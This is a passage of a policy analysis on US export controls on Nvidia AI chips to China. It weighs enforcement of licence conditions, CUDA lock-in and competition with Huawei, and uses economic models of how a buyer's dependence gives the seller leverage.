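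The argument assumes that allies joined because Washington shared the sacrifice. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan joined because it wanted to keep AI out of Chinese military hands, and because its government decided it could accept the lost sales but not a conflict with the United States. McGuire himself notes that Dutch machines contain so much American technology that Washington could restrict them without Dutch consent, though this would be unpopular. In September 2026, according to Roll Call, the Dutch government was objecting to a bill in Congress that would push allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. The Dutch had also resisted new limits under Biden, and their objection to this bill does not show that they are abandoning the existing ones.

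### Chips that nobody can take back

Brandt, another fellow at CFR, would rather rent computing power to China than sell it chips. An American cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, but a chip in a Chinese data centre keeps working even if Washington later changes its policy. If the United States traded chips for magnets, it would give up something durable in return for export approvals that Beijing could stop granting a month later.

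The imbalance is smaller than it looks, because nobody can recall a delivered magnet either, and Washington can also stop future shipments. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate over the H200, describes how the sudden halt in H20 shipments in April 2025 exposed Chinese firms that had built their systems around the chip. Chips also become outdated: at the rate of improvement Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a chip three years newer is more than four times as fast. Still, a chip does useful work for years, while a magnet goes into one car or missile.

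Brandt argues against selling chips, and someone who favors dealmaking could accept her argument. Renting them would involve more negotiation, because every renewal is a chance to bargain again, which she counts as an advantage. Renting also leaves a gap, because when the lease ends, the customer keeps any model it trained on the chips.

### How much the chips matter

Sullivan told The Wire China that strong controls on AI chips "should not be up for negotiation", because advanced AI will bring military and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender. In testimony that Khawam quotes, Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called China's shortage of advanced chips "the central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States in AI. McGuire sees the controls as continuing an old policy. He told the CFR briefing that the United States never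 let the Soviet Union have its best supercomputers, and that Nvidia now sells supercomputers "in a box".

In January 2026, McGuire estimated that a million H200s would add two and a half times as much AI compute in China that year as China's own chips would. Egan and Sanders expected the rule to allow fewer chips, but estimated that these would still amount to about twice China's domestic output and thought they would be enough to train models that match or exceed the leading American ones. They admit that estimates of Chinese production are very uncertain. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official at CFR, considers the military effects the most immediate concern, because many American commanders believe that Xi wants the ability to invade Taiwan by 2027, and China's military is seeking Nvidia chips.

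An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that commercial chip sales are no more of a threat than sales of jetliners and pickup trucks. That comparison is hard to accept for hardware that can train a frontier model. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan who has since left the administration, made a better point when he called the military rationale "a nice lie". He said that the Chinese army will use AI whether or not China gets H20s, and that the controls really serve economic competition.

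Doshi, who opposes the sales, partly agrees with Ball. He thinks that which country leads the next industrial revolution matters more than an extra American chip in a Chinese missile. This strengthens the case for withholding chips but weakens the case against bargaining over them, because governments trade economic advantages all the time. If AI chips are mainly an economic advantage, critics can't rule out a trade in principle and have to show that China has offered too little.

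Governments can negotiate even over grave military dangers. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons, but in those talks each side gave up some of its own arms to limit the other's. Sullivan's principle is easier to defend as a rule against trading security for unrelated goods such as soybeans or tax revenue. An official facing an angry industry and a summit deadline will probably undervalue a risk that may take years to appear, and a firm rule protects against that.

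At the CFR briefing, Horowitz offered the best defence of the sales he could think of. If competition in AI lasts a generation, no single chip decides it and American companies may as well sell. He doesn't accept that conclusion, because a war over Taiwan could come much sooner. McGuire conceded that a single H200 makes no difference and that modest numbers would matter much less than millions.

### Can anyone enforce the conditions?

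The January rule is meant to reduce these dangers by restricting who may use the chips. Egan and Sanders call its safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". A buyer can pass chips on once they are in China, and a banned user can order them through a front company. Egan and Sanders cite Sophgo, a Chinese firm that Huawei probably used to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. When customers rent the chips remotely, the rule relies on Chinese cloud companies to screen them, although Chinese law obliges those companies to help the military and security services.

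Checking who owns a customer doesn't reliably show whether it works for the Chinese military. CNAS cites research by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on organisations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military. Nearly three quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

McGuire adds that the Commerce Department has few ways to prove that an exporter knowingly signed a false certificate. He thinks the rule would block most or all sales if officials applied it strictly, and would protect nothing if they applied it loosely. He concludes that no policy on selling AI chips to China can be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective" of American security.

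The licences BIS later granted partly support him. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. But according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences. Being on the list also doesn't prove that a company will share its chips with the army. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts for help with its sales.

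A ban is easier to police than the January rule, although some chips get past a ban too. Any restricted chip found in a Chinese data centre under a ban is evidence of a crime, while under the rule it may be there legally and investigators have to find out who is using it. Defenders of the rule can fairly say that critics are comparing it with a ban that nobody fully enforces either. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and six affiliates on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

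Lutnick told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed licence terms, but his statement is better evidence of the administration's intentions than of its ability to check compliance. Egan and Sanders suggest requiring chips to report their location, using technology that Nvidia has reportedly begun to develop. This could expose a chip that someone has moved to a military site, but it wouldn't identify a remote user.

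McGuire's conclusion still goes a little too far, because BIS can enforce some of the conditions. It can count the chips it licenses, and a laboratory can measure their speed. A low cap on the number of chips would allow some sales and limit the harm without relying on the buyer's promises. The present cap is high, and Egan and Sanders warn that it binds exporters but not the administration, which can change the rule or approve more sales at any time.

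Critics also doubt the exporter's promise that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. Egan and Sanders note that the H200 uses the same TSMC production process and packaging lines as the better Blackwell chips, and that TSMC's chief executive had described capacity as "about three times short" of demand. Howell, writing for CSIS, replies that Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips use a different process, different packaging and a newer kind of memory, so making H200s does not reduce their supply. Both can be right because they compare the H200 with different chips. Howell's case is weakest on memory, because the same few companies make both kinds of memory and had little to spare.

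### The administration's answers

The administration presents its policy as a middle path between a ban and an open market. China may buy older chips under licence, but not Blackwell chips. ITIF agrees that this keeps America's main advantage, since Nvidia has newer and better chips than the H200. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in July 2025 that the highest-end chips must remain controlled but that Washington was "not necessarily cutting everything off from China". David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, added that it is better for the United States if Chinese AI runs on American chips than on Huawei's.

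Critics answer that the middle ground keeps shifting toward more powerful chips. It was the H20 in August 2025 and the H200 by December. Trump also said in August 2025 that he might allow sales of a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50 percent. Saif Khan, who helped design Biden's controls, told The Wire China that selling unlimited numbers of such a chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy". However, the restriction on Blackwell chips has held better than critics feared. In September 2026, the administration was still trying to stop Blackwell B200s from reaching China through other countries, according to Roll Call.

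Defenders can also say that every export control weighs security against cost, and that Trump is just more open about it. Biden's officials did weigh the two. In 2023 the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia keep selling China a chip roughly equal to the A800, but other agencies and the White House overruled it. The same year, Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained that BIS too often put the commercial interests of individual companies ahead of national security.

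But Biden's officials were weighing the drawbacks of the control itself, such as lost American sales and friction with allies. Soybean purchases and a share of Nvidia's revenue are separate benefits whose value doesn't depend on how dangerous the chip is, so they don't help officials decide where to set the limit.

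## How is selling chips supposed to make a buyer dependent?

Defenders of the sales argue that developers who build on American chips will find it hard to stop using them. Unlike soybean orders or a share of Nvidia's revenue, this benefit would come from the chips themselves. Lutnick said on CNBC on 15 July 2025 that he wanted to sell China enough chips that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them.

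A buyer depends on a supplier if it can't replace that supplier without serious loss. A supplier's large market share doesn't prove dependence, because buyers often choose suppliers they could easily replace.

### The case for selling

Lutnick thought China would still have chips under a ban. According to Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*, he said China was "more than capable of building their own", so American companies had to stay "one step ahead of what they can build" to keep their Chinese customers.

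Sacks was more concerned with Huawei. He called the H20 a "deprecated chip" (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*) and argued that Nvidia could use it to win a big slice of the Chinese market. "You just don't want to hand Huawei the entire Chinese market", he said in an interview quoted by Wccftech. In December 2025 he defended the H200 sales the same way, telling Bloomberg that taking market share from Huawei with "lagging" chips was "part of our calculation" (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). By then he was no longer sure it would work, because China seemed to be turning the chips down.

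Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang makes the broadest claim, that the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". This is the first principle in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. The second is that Americans should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than anyone else. Two days before testifying, he told House members that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

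The fullest written version is the December 2025 paper from ITIF, which adds to these arguments that the sales pay for American research.

Together, these arguments make a serious case for selling chips to China, which will have AI chips whether or not Americans supply them. If it buys American chips, Huawei loses customers, Chinese engineers keep writing software for Nvidia, and Washington has something it could later withhold. Otherwise, those engineers spend their time fixing Huawei's software, and Huawei can later sell the improved product to everyone else.

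Huang valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion in 2025, so Nvidia obviously stands to gain from selling there. That is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't refute it. At the December hearing, Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said that the AI race "is not simply about market share" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Defenders of Huang's argument can agree with Scott if they can explain how market share turns into something more lasting.

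### Software that is costly to leave

Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a platform that Nvidia owns and that runs only on its chips. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. A team that switches from one to the other may have to replace several layers of work.

| Layer | What the team has on Nvidia chips | What it has to do to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | Models written in PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX | Find a version that works on the new chip, or rewrite for Huawei's MindSpore |
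| Libraries | Ready-made code for common jobs, such as cuBLAS for multiplying matrices and NCCL for moving data between chips | Swap in Huawei's libraries and check that the results still match |
| Kernels | Small programs tuned to run one operation fast on one kind of chip | Rewrite and retune them |
| Tools | Familiar programs for finding errors and slow code | Learn new ones, or build what is missing |
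| Skills | Engineers who know how Nvidia's chips behave | Retrain them or hire others |

Switching chips is much harder for some teams than for others. A student who writes ordinary PyTorch may barely notice the change, as long as someone else has adapted PyTorch to the new chip. A company that trains a large model across thousands of chips has probably written its own kernels and has to rewrite them. Until it does, the model runs slowly. If the old kernels halve the model's speed, the company needs twice as many chips for the same work, just as it would if the chips themselves were half as fast.

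Huang gave his longest account of why developers stay with CUDA in April 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that when a program fails, developers want the mistake to be in their own code and not in the large amount of code beneath it, and users have spent years finding CUDA's bugs. Developers also want their software to run in many places. Several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are in use, and every major cloud company rents them out. Huang added that Nvidia's engineers often double the speed of a customer's software, and a customer who left would lose that help. "We are not a car", he said, arguing that a driver can change brands overnight but replacing a computing platform takes enormous time and effort.

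Patel replied that the biggest developers have already done it. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPU chips, and Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. OpenAI writes kernels in Triton, a language that can also target other makers' chips. Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend". He denied that switching was easy, but did not deny that it was possible. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND had already told the podcaster Jordan Schneider in August 2025, in *EMERGENCY POD*, that leaving CUDA takes a one-time effort, which large American companies have made and Chinese ones will eventually make too.

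Lock-in is therefore likely to be weakest among the buyers who matter most to Washington. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can afford hundreds of engineers to rewrite kernels, while a small company or university laboratory usually can't. The rewriting is also getting cheaper. Patel pointed out that AI models are good at tasks whose results a computer can check, and writing kernels is one of them, since a computer can test whether a kernel is correct and fast. Huang said that Nvidia already uses "a ton of AI" to write its own kernels.

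Lock-in makes a company dependent only if switching away from Nvidia's CUDA software would cost the company more than it would gain, and if the company keeps writing new software that runs only on CUDA. The clearest sign would be Chinese companies paying extra for Nvidia chips when a Huawei chip of similar speed was available. Another would be attempts to switch to Huawei that took years or failed.

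CUDA can also lose developers permanently. ITIF warns that developers who have made the effort to switch may not want to switch back, which is why it calls the H200 a "window of opportunity". If that is right, a long ban would lock Chinese developers in to Huawei, and selling them chips afterwards would do much less to make them dependent than selling them chips now.

### Taking customers from Huawei

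Sacks's argument works even if CUDA doesn't lock buyers in. When Nvidia wins an order, Huawei loses the money and a customer who would have reported faults in its software and perhaps fixed some. The factory that makes Huawei's chips also loses practice. Chipmakers learn to get more working chips from each silicon wafer by producing in volume. China would then remain dependent because its own alternative stayed poor. Heim, who opposes the sales, agrees that the fewer people use Huawei's software, the worse it will be.

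But Nvidia can take customers from Huawei only if Huawei has chips to sell them. In August 2025, Heim put Huawei's output for the year at about 200,000 AI chips and cited projections that Nvidia might sell China a million H20s. Suppose Chinese companies wanted 1.2 million chips that year. Huawei would sell all 200,000 of its chips with or without Nvidia's sales, and the H20s would go to buyers Huawei couldn't supply. China would have six times as many chips as it would without the H20s.

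Huang told Patel that Huawei was shipping "millions" of chips after a record year. If he is right, Nvidia can displace some of them. The argument for depriving Huawei of sales therefore gets stronger as Chinese production grows, and was probably weakest when Lutnick and Sacks first made it.

Beijing can also protect Huawei's sales by subsidising its chips or telling companies to buy them. Huawei's main manufacturer, the Chinese firm SMIC, also makes large numbers of smartphone chips, so it gets much of its manufacturing practice however many AI chips Huawei sells. Heim compared Nvidia to Volkswagen, which made a great deal of money in China but didn't prevent the rise of the Chinese carmaker BYD. Patel made a similar point about Tesla and the iPhone. Huang would point out that cars and phones have nothing like CUDA, so their buyers could switch to a local brand without rewriting software.

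If Nvidia's chip sales were hurting Huawei, Huawei would have unsold chips, or it would cut prices and delay new production after Nvidia returned to the market. A rise in Nvidia's sales would not prove that Huawei was hurt, because the whole market may have grown.

### Paying for American research

ITIF wants American chipmakers to spend their Chinese revenue on developing the next generation of chips. This would make Chinese buyers more dependent indirectly, by helping to keep American chips better than the alternatives, so that buyers would lose more by switching suppliers.

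This matters only if the money pays for research that would not happen otherwise. Nvidia does not look short of money, and licensed sales to China made up only about 2 percent of its revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Even the whole $50 billion market that Huang described would equal only about 11 percent of Nvidia's annual revenue at the current rate. When Patel asked why Nvidia did not develop several very different kinds of chip at once, Huang said that it could, but had simulated the alternatives and found them worse. That suggests the company is limited more by ideas than by funds, at least in developing new kinds of chip.

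While TSMC is short of capacity, a chip sold in China may be one that Nvidia could have sold elsewhere, in which case the sale brings in little or no extra money.

The argument applies better to other companies than to Nvidia. Schneider noted that Intel had earned about 35 percent of its revenue from selling processors to China, and that some makers of chip machinery had earned 30 to 40 percent there in recent years. A company that loses a third of its sales may well have to cut research. Evidence that this applies to Nvidia would be projects that it cancelled when Chinese sales stopped or started when they resumed.

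### Developers who carry the platform abroad

Huang often says that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China. In October 2025, he said it would be "a mistake to not have those researchers build AI on American technology", according to Fortune (2025). He worries about what happens when their work leaves China.

Many Chinese developers release open models, which anyone can download and run. A developer tunes a model to the chips it has, for instance by choosing number formats and kernels that suit them. A company in India or the Gulf that downloads the model will find that it runs best on the same kind of chip, which gives the company a reason to buy that kind. Its engineers then learn the platform and write more software for it. As long as Chinese models come tuned for Nvidia's chips, their spread helps Nvidia sell more of them. Huang told Patel that if a new model from DeepSeek,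 one of the best-known Chinese developers, came out on Huawei's chips first, it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation".

In this case the dependent buyers would mostly be outside China. Sacks warned of the same danger, Tom's Hardware reported, when he said that if the US restricted sales too tightly, Americans might one day find that "Huawei is everywhere".

Patel doubted that a model would sell many chips, because engineers can adapt an open model to other hardware. Huang said that tuning by Nvidia's engineers commonly makes a customer's model run one and a half to three times as fast. That is a large gain, but differences between chips can be larger. Nvidia's B300 has more than four times the processing performance of Huawei's 910C, so a foreign buyer might do better to run the Chinese model on the American chip. Huawei can compensate with lower prices or more chips per system, and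 it will eventually replace the 910C. Huang also thinks that the age of a chip's manufacturing process matters less than its design and software. He said that Blackwell is up to 50 times better than Hopper, although its transistors improved by only about 75 percent.

For Chinese models to draw foreign buyers to Huawei, as Huang fears, the models must run noticeably better on the chips they were developed on, the difference must be large enough to change what people buy, and Huawei must have chips to spare for export. If foreign companies began ordering Huawei systems to run a popular Chinese model, that would be good evidence for his fear. Selling American chips to China could prevent this only if Chinese developers used them for their main work.

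Patel's more serious objection was that an American platform does not make a model any safer. He asked how it would be good if a Chinese laboratory used Nvidia chips to train a model that could break into American computer systems. "It's not good", Huang agreed. He thought the answer was to keep the United States ahead and to talk with Chinese researchers. Heim adds that a chip comes with no values or conditions attached, and its owner can run anything on it.

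### A supply that can stop

If Chinese companies could not do without American chips, Washington could threaten to stop selling them. Chris Miller, Heim's fellow guest, explained the reasoning by comparing AI chips to the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. A country that relies on those machines may need a decade to replace them, so it has to care what the supplier wants. Miller divided the question of whether AI chips work the same way into three: how dependent China is willing to become, how dependent it could be made, and whether the United States could ever use that dependence.

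Defenders of the sales are vague about how the US could use a buyer's dependence. Lutnick spoke of keeping customers, and Huang speaks of competing for them. ITIF writes of keeping China "on the hook", which at least hints that someone could use the dependence to apply pressure. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) says Huang defends licensed sales as a way to preserve American influence, but it is unclear what the US would have influence over.

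Delivered chips keep running, so a cutoff would hurt only later, as Chinese companies needed more and newer chips. The threat can work only if China has no good replacement by then, and if Beijing believes both that Washington would stop the sales and that it would resume them in return for a concession. The evidence that the threat works would be China changing a policy it cared about to keep the chips coming.

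### How the mechanisms get in each other's way

Threatening to cut off supply gives buyers a reason to develop alternatives, which weakens the dependence that makes the threat effective. A company that would lose $1 billion in a cutoff, and sees a one-in-ten chance of one each year, has reason to spend up to $100 million a year on an alternative. In August 2025, four months after Washington had stopped H20 sales without warning, Heim said that China's big cloud companies were all buying Huawei chips alongside Nvidia's because they did not know when they would next be cut off. He feared that American sales would simply meet their needs while they switched to Huawei.

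Anyone who wants lock-in should therefore promise steady supply and keep that promise. But using the buyer's dependence as leverage requires being ready to break the promise, which is probably possible only once or twice.

The fee causes a different problem. Suppose Nvidia wants $100 for a chip and the government adds a $25 charge. If Nvidia passes the charge on, Huawei's chips look cheaper by comparison. If Nvidia absorbs it, a quarter of the money meant for research goes to the Treasury. Some mixture of the two is likely, and neither helps make China dependent. This is why ITIF supports the sales but opposes the 25 percent fee. It points out that Beijing is spending tens of billions of dollars to support its chipmakers while Washington taxes the company competing with them. The charge may not have lost Nvidia many orders, given how much Chinese companies wanted the H200. Still, an administration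 that expected dependence to be valuable would have little reason to risk it for $600 million.

Limits on quantity also make it harder to create dependence. BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that exporters asked to send. Some of those requests may have been inflated, but if they reflected real demand, the government left about 2.5 million sales open to Huawei. A lower cap would be safer but would win even less of the market. Limits on performance involve the same tradeoff, since an older chip gives China less computing power but is also easier for Huawei to match.

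The deepest conflict is over how much China needs the chips. ITIF argues that the sales are safe because China does not need H200s to compete. It says China already has about a quarter of the world's data-centre computing capacity, which is more than it can use. In the same paper, ITIF also sees a chance to keep China reliant on the chips. Patel noticed a similar tension in Huang's position. Huang said that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because Nvidia's chips were better, but also that China would manage without them.

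Huang answered that people take the better product when they can get it and the only product when they can't. That is consistent, but it describes a preference rather than dependence. A buyer that prefers Nvidia but can manage with Huawei will give Nvidia a large market share and Washington little leverage. If China would instead suffer badly without American chips, then the chips must be adding a good deal to what China can do, as critics of the sales have said all along. Defenders can reply that the aim is to keep the benefit to China small now and make switching away hard later. That is possible in principle, mostly through software, but CUDA would have to create nearly all of the dependence.

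### How to measure dependence

The American share of new chip purchases is the measure that responds fastest. It shows what buyers are choosing, or what their governments allow them to choose, but it is easy to misread. Huang has said that Nvidia's share in China fell from 95 percent to about half under the controls, and Schneider objected that Huawei had not necessarily gained much. For example, if Nvidia sells 95 chips and Huawei sells 5, and controls then cut Nvidia's sales to 5, Nvidia's share drops to half even though Huawei's sales haven't changed.

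The American share of installed compute (all processing capacity in use) changes more slowly than the American share of new purchases. If a company with 100,000 Nvidia chips bought 50,000 equally fast Huawei chips this year and nothing from Nvidia, the American share would be zero for its new purchases but still 67 percent for its installed compute. The installed share indicates how much existing work runs on American chips, but a high share may only reflect old purchases. Smuggled and rented chips also make installed compute hard to count.

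Neither share measures how hard it would be to switch suppliers, so the cost and time of doing so need to be measured separately. The best evidence comes from how many engineers companies needed when they tried to switch, how long the work took, and how much speed they lost. It matters whether they moved inference or training, because inference is generally easier to move. A company may move inference to Huawei chips within months while still training on Nvidia chips.

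The last measure is whether the buyer changes its behaviour when the supplier threatens to stop selling. Only this measure tests leverage directly, but it is also the rarest because it requires a clear demand and a believable threat. If Washington cut off the chips and China responded only by ordering more from Huawei, the sales would have failed to produce leverage, however large Nvidia's share had been.

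## When does a buyer's dependence give the seller leverage?

Even a buyer that badly needs a product will give in to a threat only if it considers losing the supply worse than doing what the seller asks. If it anticipates the threat, it may find a substitute in time. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1940s, mostly in ordinary trade, oil and payment systems, but much of what they found applies to chips.

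### How trade turns into power

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), after Nazi Germany had drawn the small countries of south-eastern Europe into its trade. He distinguished two ways trade makes a country powerful. Through the supply effect, the country gets goods it needs, above all for war. Through the influence effect, its partners come to need the trade, so it can threaten to cut them off. The country has more influence when the partner gains more from the trade and when adjusting to its loss would take longer and hurt more. It also has more influence if whole industries in the partner country depend on the trade, because they will lobby their government to keep it.

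An American AI chip sold to China gives China compute, the supply effect, as soon as the chip starts running. The influence effect, which is leverage for the United States, comes later, if at all.

Hirschman also saw that influence requires one side to depend on the trade much more than the other. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, and Bulgaria for less than 2 percent of Germany's. Nvidia's position as a seller looked similar in late 2026. Licensed sales to China brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, so it could afford to stop them. But China is better able than Bulgaria was to replace what it buys, because it has a large chip industry and its government can pay for a substitute. Germany also paid more than world prices for some East European goods. Hirschman denied that influence required such subsidies, but a 25 percent charge on the chips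 works in the opposite direction.

The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing for interest.co.nz, sees the same strategy in Trump's use of the American market and American technology. He notes that other countries are responding by pursuing the supply effect, trading more with friendly partners, stockpiling rare earths and trying to make more of their own chips.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability. A buyer's sensitivity is the harm it suffers before it changes its policies, and its vulnerability is the harm that remains after it has done what it can to adapt. A Chinese cloud company that loses months of work when its H20 orders stop is sensitive but not vulnerable if it can move to Huawei within a year with little lasting harm. A seller can exploit sensitivity by making threats in a short dispute, but it has lasting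 leverage only if the buyer is vulnerable.

Keohane and Nye expected most dependence to be mutual, and one-sided dependence to fade as new suppliers appeared. Farrell and Newman (2019) argued in *Weaponised interdependence* that global networks often produce lasting imbalances. Money, data and goods pass through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect), but only if it also has institutions that can give the hub's owners orders. The European Union, for instance, could control SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions, only when its members agreed unanimously.

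The United States meets both conditions for AI chips. Nvidia is an American company, and BIS can stop its shipments with a letter. Farrell and Newman cite oil as a market where the method fails, because buyers can turn to many sellers.

A seller's leverage also depends on how much stock buyers hold and how long they need to approve new suppliers and build new capacity, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). It adds that a second chip designer gives buyers little protection if both designers rely on the same factory or memory supplier. This matters for China because the factories that make Huawei's chips still use foreign machinery. Washington would therefore have some leverage over Chinese AI even if Nvidia never sold another chip in China.

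*Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's bet on electric-vehicle batteries, observes that a country that controls a hub will resist its customers' efforts to diversify, since its leverage lasts only as long as they keep relying mainly on it.

### How much a threat is worth

A government that can cut off a buyer needs to know how much the buyer would give up to prevent it. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this formally. In the model, all governments first choose policies such as subsidies and import restrictions. A dominant country, the hegemon, then threatens to withhold its products unless foreign firms meet its demands. Each firm compares its inside option (meeting the demands and keeping the products) with its outside option (refusing and doing without). The hegemon's power comes from the difference in value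 between the two. It can increase that difference by making its own products more attractive or by making the alternatives worse, as Sacks hoped to do by taking customers from Huawei.

A government selling access to chips can demand money, trade restrictions or political concessions, but their combined burden can't exceed what the buyer would lose without the chips. Suppose a buyer would lose the equivalent of $40 without American chips. If the government already takes $25 through a higher price, the buyer will accept political demands worth only another $15 before it walks away. Commercial bargaining and strategic leverage therefore compete, because the more the government charges for the chips, the less it can demand in political concessions.

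In a companion paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger explain why a hegemon can gain more by threatening foreign firms than by threatening their government. A firm considers only its own losses from complying, which may be much smaller than the hegemon's gain. The January 2026 licence rule relies on this difference. A Chinese cloud company loses little by naming its remote users, even if Beijing would rather keep them secret. But Beijing can forbid Chinese companies to comply, or to buy the chips at all, and then Washington has to bargain with a government that cares about more than profits.

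The model also shows why a seller's market share matters most when it is nearly total. Clayton and colleagues assume a constant elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how readily buyers change suppliers. With an elasticity of 5, a 1 percent rise in the price of American chips relative to Chinese ones leads buyers to shift the ratio of the two by about 5 percent. If the seller has a share *s* of the buyer's spending on chips and the elasticity is *e*, the standard formula for the effect of a cutoff is

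rise in the buyer's costs = (1 − s)^(−1/(e − 1)) − 1

| Seller's share of spending | Rise in costs, elasticity 5 | Rise in costs, elasticity 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 8% |
| 85% | 61% | 23% |
| 95% | 111% | 39% |

When the seller's market share falls from 95 to 85 percent, the harm it can do to buyers falls by more than 40 percent, so even a rival with 15 percent of the market protects buyers a good deal. Ease of switching matters just as much. A seller with 95 percent of the market can do less harm to buyers who switch easily than a seller with 85 percent can do to buyers who don't.

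By Huang's figures, Nvidia's share in China fell from 95 percent to about half. With an elasticity of 5, the cost of a cutoff would have fallen from 111 percent to 19 percent. The formula probably overstates this drop. It assumes that buyers choose freely, but Nvidia lost some of its share because Washington stopped the sales. It also assumes that the remaining supplier can meet the extra demand at its old price, but in 2025 Huawei could not make nearly enough chips. Both assumptions make the formula understate the cost of a cutoff.

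### When the buyer pays to escape

Clayton and colleagues expect buyers to prepare for a threat. Suppose foreign chips are worth 100 a year to a country and domestic chips are worth 60, so the country would lose 40 a year in a cutoff. It could raise the value of its own chips to 90 by spending 8 a year.

| | Without the spending | With the spending |
|---|---|---|
| Value of domestic chips | 60 | 90 |
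| Cost of a cutoff | 40 | 10 |
| Expected yearly cost at a 25% chance of cutoff | 10 | 2.5 + 8 = 10.5 |
| Expected yearly cost at a 50% chance of cutoff | 20 | 5 + 8 = 13 |

At a 25 percent chance of a cutoff each year, the spending saves 7.5 on average, which is less than its cost of 8. At 50 percent it saves 15 and is worth it. The break-even point is 8/30, or about 27 percent, so a small change in the buyer's expectations can change its decision.

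When a seller announces that it wants the buyer to be dependent, as Lutnick did on television, the buyer has reason to expect more cutoffs, because people who seek leverage over a customer have usually thought about using it. If the announcement raises the buyer's estimate of the chance of a cutoff from 25 percent to 50 percent, the buyer invests in better domestic chips, and the threat's value to the seller falls from 40 to 10. Reassuring the buyer afterwards does not restore the lost 30, because the better chips already exist.

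The buyer's estimate should include successful threats as well as actual cutoffs. A buyer that gives up something worth 40 to keep the chips coming has lost as much as if it had refused. A seller who often makes threats but rarely carries them out therefore gives the buyer just as much reason to invest.

The buyer also has to believe that giving in will help. If a concession would still leave a 50% chance of a cutoff, it saves the buyer only 20 on average, so the buyer will offer no more than that.

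Restraint can therefore benefit the seller. In the example, a seller that uses its threat in one year out of four can extract up to 40 each time, or 10 a year on average. If it uses the threat every other year, the buyer invests, and the seller can extract only 10 each time, or 5 a year. Clayton and colleagues prove more generally that a hegemon can gain power by committing to limit its coercion, because other countries then stay in its network. In their simplest model, of payment systems, other countries cut themselves off from the hegemon completely if it makes no such commitment. Every country is then worse off than it would be without the coercion and the defences against it.

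Washington would find such a commitment hard to make. BIS stopped H20 sales in April 2025 without publishing a rule, and a later US order disrupted allies' access to AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The order concerned models rather than chips, and its stated purpose was security. Even so, a Chinese official is unlikely to think that China faces a lower risk of a cutoff than Britain does.

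Chinese companies may have less reason than their government to switch from Nvidia to Huawei. A company that pays engineers to repair Huawei's software also helps its competitors, so it may prefer to let someone else do the work. The government counts the benefit to the whole country, so it has reason to subsidise domestic chips or restrict foreign ones. Chinese developers might keep preferring Nvidia for years while Beijing pushes them away from it.

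### Chips that keep running

Installed chips keep working after a cutoff, so the buyer's loss builds up slowly. The worked example leaves this out and removes every foreign chip at once. Suppose the buyer replaces a quarter of its chips each year. In the first year after a cutoff, a quarter of them are domestic and the loss is 10 rather than 40. In the second year it is 20. If the buyer raises the value of its new domestic chips to 90 by the third year, the loss peaks at 25 in the fourth year and then falls towards 10.

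In this version, the seller can never impose the loss of 40 that was supposed to give it leverage. The buyer can also save money by waiting until a cutoff to develop its own chips, if it can develop them quickly enough. A stockpile of spare chips gives it more time.

Rapid growth makes the threat of a cutoff stronger again. A buyer that wants to double its computing capacity within a year needs as many new chips as it already has. If a cutoff means that half of its chips must then be domestic, it loses 20 out of every 100 in the first year. A cutoff therefore does much more harm to a country that is expanding quickly than to one that is satisfied with its current capacity.

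### A limit that rewards catching up

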